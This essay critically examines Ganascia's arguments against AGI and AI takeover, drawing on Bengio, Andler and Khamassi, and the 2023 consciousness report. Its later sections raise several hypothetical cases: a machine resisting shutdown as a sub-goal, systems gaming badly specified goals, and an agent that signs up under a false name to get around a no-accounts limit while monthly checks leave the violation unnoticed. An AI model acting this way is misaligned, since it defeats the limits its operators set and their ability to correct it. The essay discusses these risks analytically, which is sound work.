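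A proof is still an achievement in one field, and general intelligence requires breadth. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that he enjoyed setting chatbots logic puzzles and watching them fail, and that a small change to a familiar situation could produce completely wrong results. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests for this weakness by placing the player in unfamiliar environments without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the best models initially scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and 100% in a set-up tailored to OpenAI's models. The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much the software around a model can matter, but even the lower score is far higher than Ganascia's puzzles would have suggested in 2024.

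AI models do less well on ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. People at Epoch graded the work by hand, and Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Fable 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Ganascia's distrust of reducing ability to a single number looks justified here.

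Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, calls such unevenness "jagged intelligence". According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he considers AGI a poor milestone because a system can be very strong in some respects and weak in others. He also thinks that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. So he accepts something like Ganascia's plurality but draws the opposite practical lesson, because a machine without general intelligence could still do a great deal of harm.

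Physical skill is another gap. Zoom Tech reports that Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, still doubts that language models are enough for general intelligence, because current systems cannot do practical things that a child learns naturally. He wants machines to learn models of the world so they can anticipate the consequences of their actions. SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025), which announces a programme with Ganascia among the guests, similarly states that a strong AI must be able to open a door or pick up a glass of water. Whether this gap counts against AGI depends on the definition. Planning around the physical world is an intellectual task, although opening a door is not usually considered one.

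By late 2026, Ganascia could no longer say that strong AI had no experimental support. A single kind of system had proved a famous theorem and learned to handle unfamiliar puzzles, and much of its ability came from a shared training process. But Epoch's results are good evidence that AGI had not arrived.

### Bengio's argument that machines can surpass people

One argument that machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence starts from the brain rather than from current AI systems. Bengio makes it in *Superintelligence*, a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's book. He argues that brains are complex machines whose workings scientists understand better and better. Since brains prove that a physical system can have at least human intelligence, he sees no reason to think that people cannot build one. Evolution also left people with biases, such as a need for status and a readiness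 to accept their group's beliefs. A machine could do without many of these and have access to more data and memory. Bengio is therefore confident that it will be possible to build AIs smarter than we are.

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers can reproduce it on a computer. Someone who thinks neurons do something essential that no program can imitate will reject Bengio's inference. Ganascia can't easily make this objection, because he concedes that machines may come to emulate every cognitive capacity better than people do. His remaining objection is that they would lack consciousness, which is a separate matter from how well they perform.

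Bengio agrees with Ganascia about predicted dates, writing that there is no scientific basis for predicting the pace of AI and that people should be more wary the more precise such a prediction seems. Ganascia gives an example in his history of the field in the UNESCO Courier. In 1958 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, forecast that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess, which gave critics reason to scoff. A machine eventually beat the world champion, 29 years after Simon's deadline.

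Bengio is also much less sure that machines could become wildly more intelligent than people, because many computational problems run into what he calls an exponential wall. For the hardest of these, every known method that guarantees the best answer may need about twice as much work for each added item. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024, and one a million times faster could handle about 20 more. For such problems, even exponential growth in computing power brings only linear progress. However, people face the same limits, and both people and machines often manage with approximate answers, so these limits are a better argument against unlimited superintelligence than against machines that surpass us.

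## Can machines have a will or consciousness of their own?

Ganascia concedes that machines can do a great deal, so his case against a takeover rests mainly on what he thinks they lack. In his 2018 article in the UNESCO Courier, he calls their autonomy "purely technological" because it consists only of material chains of causes. He says they lack moral autonomy because they have no will of their own and stay bound to the goals people assign them, though he allows that they may confuse and mislead us along the way.

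The point about material causes does little to support Ganascia. Most scientists think that human decisions also result from material causes in the brain, and few conclude that people have no will. The difference between the two kinds of autonomy must lie in who sets the goals.

### The car that refuses to go to the beach

Ganascia illustrated the difference to Visionary Marketing with a self-driving car. An ordinary one has technical autonomy because it chooses its lane and speed without asking anyone, but it goes where the passenger tells it. Ganascia then imagines a car with a goal of its own, which refuses to drive to the beach because there is too much sand and takes the passenger to the cinema instead, where the car parks are very clean. He says such a machine would be a disaster and fortunately does not exist.

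But a car could do the same thing without any end of its own. Suppose the manufacturer wants to keep cleaning costs down and programs the car to choose the trip with the highest score. A trip gets 10 points if it goes to the destination the passenger asked for and 4 points if it goes anywhere else, and it loses 8 points if there is sand. The beach scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the cinema scores 4, so the car drives to the cinema. The passenger ends up in the wrong place even though the car has followed its assigned goal perfectly.

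Ganascia's example of a machine without a will is the calculator Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s. Pascal wrote that its effects come closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it does nothing to make us attribute a will to it, as we do to animals. On this view, thought and will are separate, so a machine can get better at thinking without acquiring a will. Ganascia can therefore call the performance of today's AI extraordinary and still hold that machines have no will of their own.

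But Pascal was judging by behaviour, and his machine did nothing until someone entered a number. We attribute a will to a dog partly because it looks for another way to its food when someone shuts the door. AI systems now do the same when something blocks them, so anyone who denies them a will needs a reason besides their behaviour. Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues give several in *Anthropomorphisme*. Animals share an evolutionary history with us, and some share the brain structures that give rise to our mental states, whereas artificial neural networks differ greatly from brains in structure and material. Language models also learn from human writing, so we should expect them to sound like us whether or not they want anything. These are good reasons to doubt that machines have a will, but they don't show that machines cannot have one.

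### Degrees of autonomy

*IA, quo vadis ?* (Andler and Khamassi, 2025) distinguishes original autonomy from derived autonomy, a distinction close to Ganascia's. Daniel Andler is a philosopher, and Mehdi Khamassi works on robotics and cognitive science. Their example is a submarine that recovers an object from a wreck. The submarine works out its own path and movements, but its autonomy is derived because its operator decided to send it and chose its mission.

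Derived autonomy comes in degrees. Early autonomous robots chose only their actions, by trial and error. Some robots now also choose sub-goals. A robot meant to become unbeatable at chess might decide to recharge its battery, then practise handling the pieces, and only then play.

| Machine | Chooses its actions | Chooses its sub-goals | Chooses its final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot repeating one movement | no | no | no |
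| Early trial-and-error robot | yes | no | no |
| Robot that plans its own learning | yes | yes | no |
| Ganascia's imaginary car | yes | yes | yes |

Engineers have a practical reason to let machines choose sub-goals. Andler and Khamassi describe a maze in which a robot must first go a long way south to reach an exit in the north. If the designer rewards robots only for getting closer to the exit, the ones that explore the south lose points and the search fails. The search works better if the designer also rewards robots for trying new paths, which lets them look where the designer would not have looked. Andler and Khamassi conclude that general intelligence requires some autonomy of this kind. Ganascia's category of technical autonomy therefore covers both a thermostat and a machine that makes long plans nobody has checked, and the second is much harder to control.

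### Three senses of consciousness

Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that consciousness is "the crux of the problem" and that people use the word in three senses. In one sense, they project a mind onto a device, as when they say Siri is mistaken, or a robot vacuum cleaner went into a corner because it knows there is dust there. He connects this habit with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of intentional systems, and he sees nothing wrong with it.

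People also use the word "consciousness" for reflection on their own conduct, including whether it is right. Ganascia grants that machines can do a version of this. A program can examine its past attempts and do better next time, and his team works on programs that consider the consequences of possible actions, then choose the one that best fits the rules people have given them.

The remaining sense is felt emotion, which he thinks is probably the most important. He denies that machines can feel, but he mostly assumes this instead of arguing for it. His example of the car that won't go to the beach shows that a machine with feelings could be a nuisance, which is no evidence that nobody can build one. He also says that in all his years of working on AI he has never seen a "non-human mind". His experience is some evidence, but nobody can observe feelings directly, even in another person.

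The example also treats feeling and will as if they came together. A dog usually obeys even though it has feelings. The car with the badly designed score feels nothing, yet it disobeys its passenger. A machine could in principle have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant and that give it no reason to resist anyone.

Dennett's work supports Ganascia less than Ganascia seems to think. Nahon and colleagues explain that Dennett described predicting what a computer will do from its design, from the laws of physics, or by treating it as a rational agent with intentions. Only the third method is practical against a chess program, because the program is too complex for the other two. Ganascia considers the attributed intentions a convenient projection. Dennett went further and held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict it by attributing them to it, and that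 there is nothing more to having them. Nahon and colleagues report that Martela used Dennett's work in 2025 to argue that AI agents built on language models have a "functional free will".

Nahon and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that even though designers cannot explain the behaviour of the most advanced systems, knowledge of the design still rules out intentions and emotions, because nothing in how these systems work justifies attributing either to them. They argue the point more fully than Ganascia does, but their argument proves less than they say. If nothing justifies attributing emotions to a machine, we should not believe that it has them, but that does not mean we know it has none. Khamassi himself writes with Andler that nobody, including the builders, can fully explain how language models do what they do.

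### What the 2023 report found

Ganascia describes the opposing view inaccurately. He told Visionary Marketing that Yoshua Bengio had co-authored an 88-page article explaining that today's machines show signs of consciousness and suggesting that they would soon be conscious. The article is *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues. Bengio was one of its 19 authors, and they concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness.

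They call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to feel pain or see a screen. They looked at how systems process information rather than testing chatbots through conversation, because developers can train a system to mimic human behaviour even if it works very differently. Their working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They took 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness and from work on agency and embodiment. They consider a system more likely to be conscious the more of these properties it has.

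Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory, which holds that a mind has many specialized modules that share a workspace of limited capacity. Information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to all the modules. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, explain how the team applied this to language models such as OpenAI's GPT series. These models process text in a series of layers. Each layer reads from and adds to a running record called the residual stream, which is a little like a workspace. If each module sits in particular layers, the record does not reach all the modules, because information flows only forwards. If the modules are spread across the layers, nothing separates them from the workspace. Either way, the models lack at least one of the four indicators.

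Ganascia may have been thinking of the few indicators that some systems did have. Butlin and colleagues found that existing systems clearly had one, a kind of looped processing, and arguably had part of another, the pursuit of goals learned from feedback. They also wrote that conscious AI could realistically be built in the near term if computational functionalism is true, so he is right that they took the possibility seriously. But he leaves out the condition, which matters because someone who gives functionalism a 50% chance, and thinks that computers cannot be conscious if it is false, should not put the probability that a computer is conscious above 50%, however many indicators it has.

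The team also narrowed its best-known claim. In the abstract of 21 August 2023, it wrote that there were no obvious barriers to building conscious AI systems. In the next day's version, it claimed only that there were no obvious technical barriers to building systems that satisfy the indicators. A machine could satisfy every indicator and still not be conscious if the theories behind the indicators are wrong.

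*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) keeps the earlier method, treating the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower our confidence that a particular system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends it to theories that the original team set aside, including some in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

Those theories would give Ganascia a better argument than the car, because they offer a reason to deny that machines can be conscious. Some philosophers and scientists hold that only a system that maintains itself, as living things do, can be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith adds that this self-maintenance depends on how molecules behave in water at the nanometre scale, which a computer does not reproduce. If he is right, no program will make today's hardware conscious, but the theory is controversial.

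Bengio has moved closer to Ganascia's practical view that machines should remain under human control. According to *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, he and his student Eric Elmoznino argue that believing AI to be conscious carries its own risks and could make it harder to make capable systems safe. They recommend that developers make AI more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least for now.

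### Harm without a will

Even if Ganascia is right that machines have no will and feel nothing, his conclusion that they pose no existential threat does not follow. The report he criticizes, by Butlin and colleagues, gives the standard reply that arguments for existential risk do not assume consciousness. A typical argument is that people will build AI systems that are very good at making and carrying out plans, and that these systems, if given badly chosen goals, may find extremely harmful ways to achieve them. Bostrom's warning about superintelligence has the same form.

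Andler and Khamassi give the example of a roboticist who wants a robot to move an object as fast as possible. The robot throws the object and breaks it. The roboticist could add a rule against breaking things, but would then need others against hitting people, unplugging computers and taking other people's belongings. People who grew up in a society follow such rules without anyone listing them, and a designer will probably forget some.

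Sub-goals make the problem worse. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a machine might resist shutdown to finish its work, even if it had no fear of death and no final goal except the one its owner gave it. Ganascia observes that machines stay bound to their assigned goals, but that would not prevent this resistance, because it arises from pursuing the assigned goal.

A machine can also do harm by mistake. Andler and Khamassi note that a language model works with probabilities, so it will occasionally choose an action that endangers someone even when its instructions forbid this. If each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

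None of this shows that AI will destroy humanity. A machine would have to be extremely capable to go from breaking an object to causing human extinction, and people would have to fail to stop it. Andler and Khamassi accept that badly specified goals are a problem, but they consider it exaggerated to fear that a superhuman intelligence will subjugate or eradicate our species. Ganascia could defend his conclusion similarly, by arguing that people will notice a dangerous machine and stop it in time. He would then need evidence about how well people control machines, and the question of will would hardly matter to his argument.

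Andler and Khamassi mention some evidence of that kind. Over the past twenty years, they write, military robots with very limited cognitive abilities have injured and even killed people by mistake. They also cite research in which advanced language models did not reliably follow rules people had imposed on them.

Suppose that a company asks an AI system to collect figures from a website and tells it not to create any accounts. Only members can open the page with the figures, so the system signs up under a false name and finishes the job. This would require a great deal of technical autonomy, because the system would have to find a route that nobody intended and take it without asking anyone. It would not require moral autonomy, because a system that has learned in training to keep going when something blocks it may well get around a restriction too, without any aim of its own. Yet the system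 would not be subject to the objectives people assign in the way Ganascia has in mind, because the company assigned it a limit as well as a task, and it ignored the limit.

The company could switch the system off only after noticing that it had broken the rule. If the company checked the system's records once a month, the system could go on breaking the rule for weeks. Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that people will always keep power over decisions, but they can use that power only over actions they know about.

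### The owners of the technology

Ganascia thinks we should worry about people rather than machines. "Sam Altman, in fact, is the danger!" he told Visionary Marketing, referring to the head of OpenAI. When the leaders of AI companies announce that machines will take over, he takes them to mean that the public should leave everything to them because only they understand the technology. He is just as wary of Elon Musk's plan to put chips in people's brains so that they can keep up with machines. Ganascia says Musk would then decide what goes into our heads, which would be the worst dictatorship anyone has imagined. He had already warned La Réserve Magazine that whoever controlled a memory implant could insert or erase whatever they liked.

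Ganascia argues that democratic states govern particular territories under strict rules, while digital technology gives enormous power to forces that answer to nobody. He gives few examples, but Andler and Khamassi, who cite his book on this point, give several. Some of the largest technology companies closed their AI ethics teams in the early 2020s. Google dropped its internal ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance. Google had also gained access to the medical records of 1.6 million British patients, which the health service had entrusted to DeepMind, the AI company Google bought in 2014.

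The danger that people will use machines to dominate others is real, and it does not depend on machines having a will or on any forecast about superintelligence. An obedient machine is more useful for this purpose than one that can refuse, so Ganascia's denial that machines can refuse orders gives him more reason to worry about who gives them.

Ganascia is less convincing when he treats the danger from AI's owners as an alternative to the danger from machines. The companies that own AI choose its goals and decide how long to test it and when to release it. Andler and Khamassi write that the race for first place pushes people to act too fast and skip the usual checks. Those checks would also show a company that it had specified a goal badly, so the conduct Ganascia warns about makes the accidents he discounts more likely.
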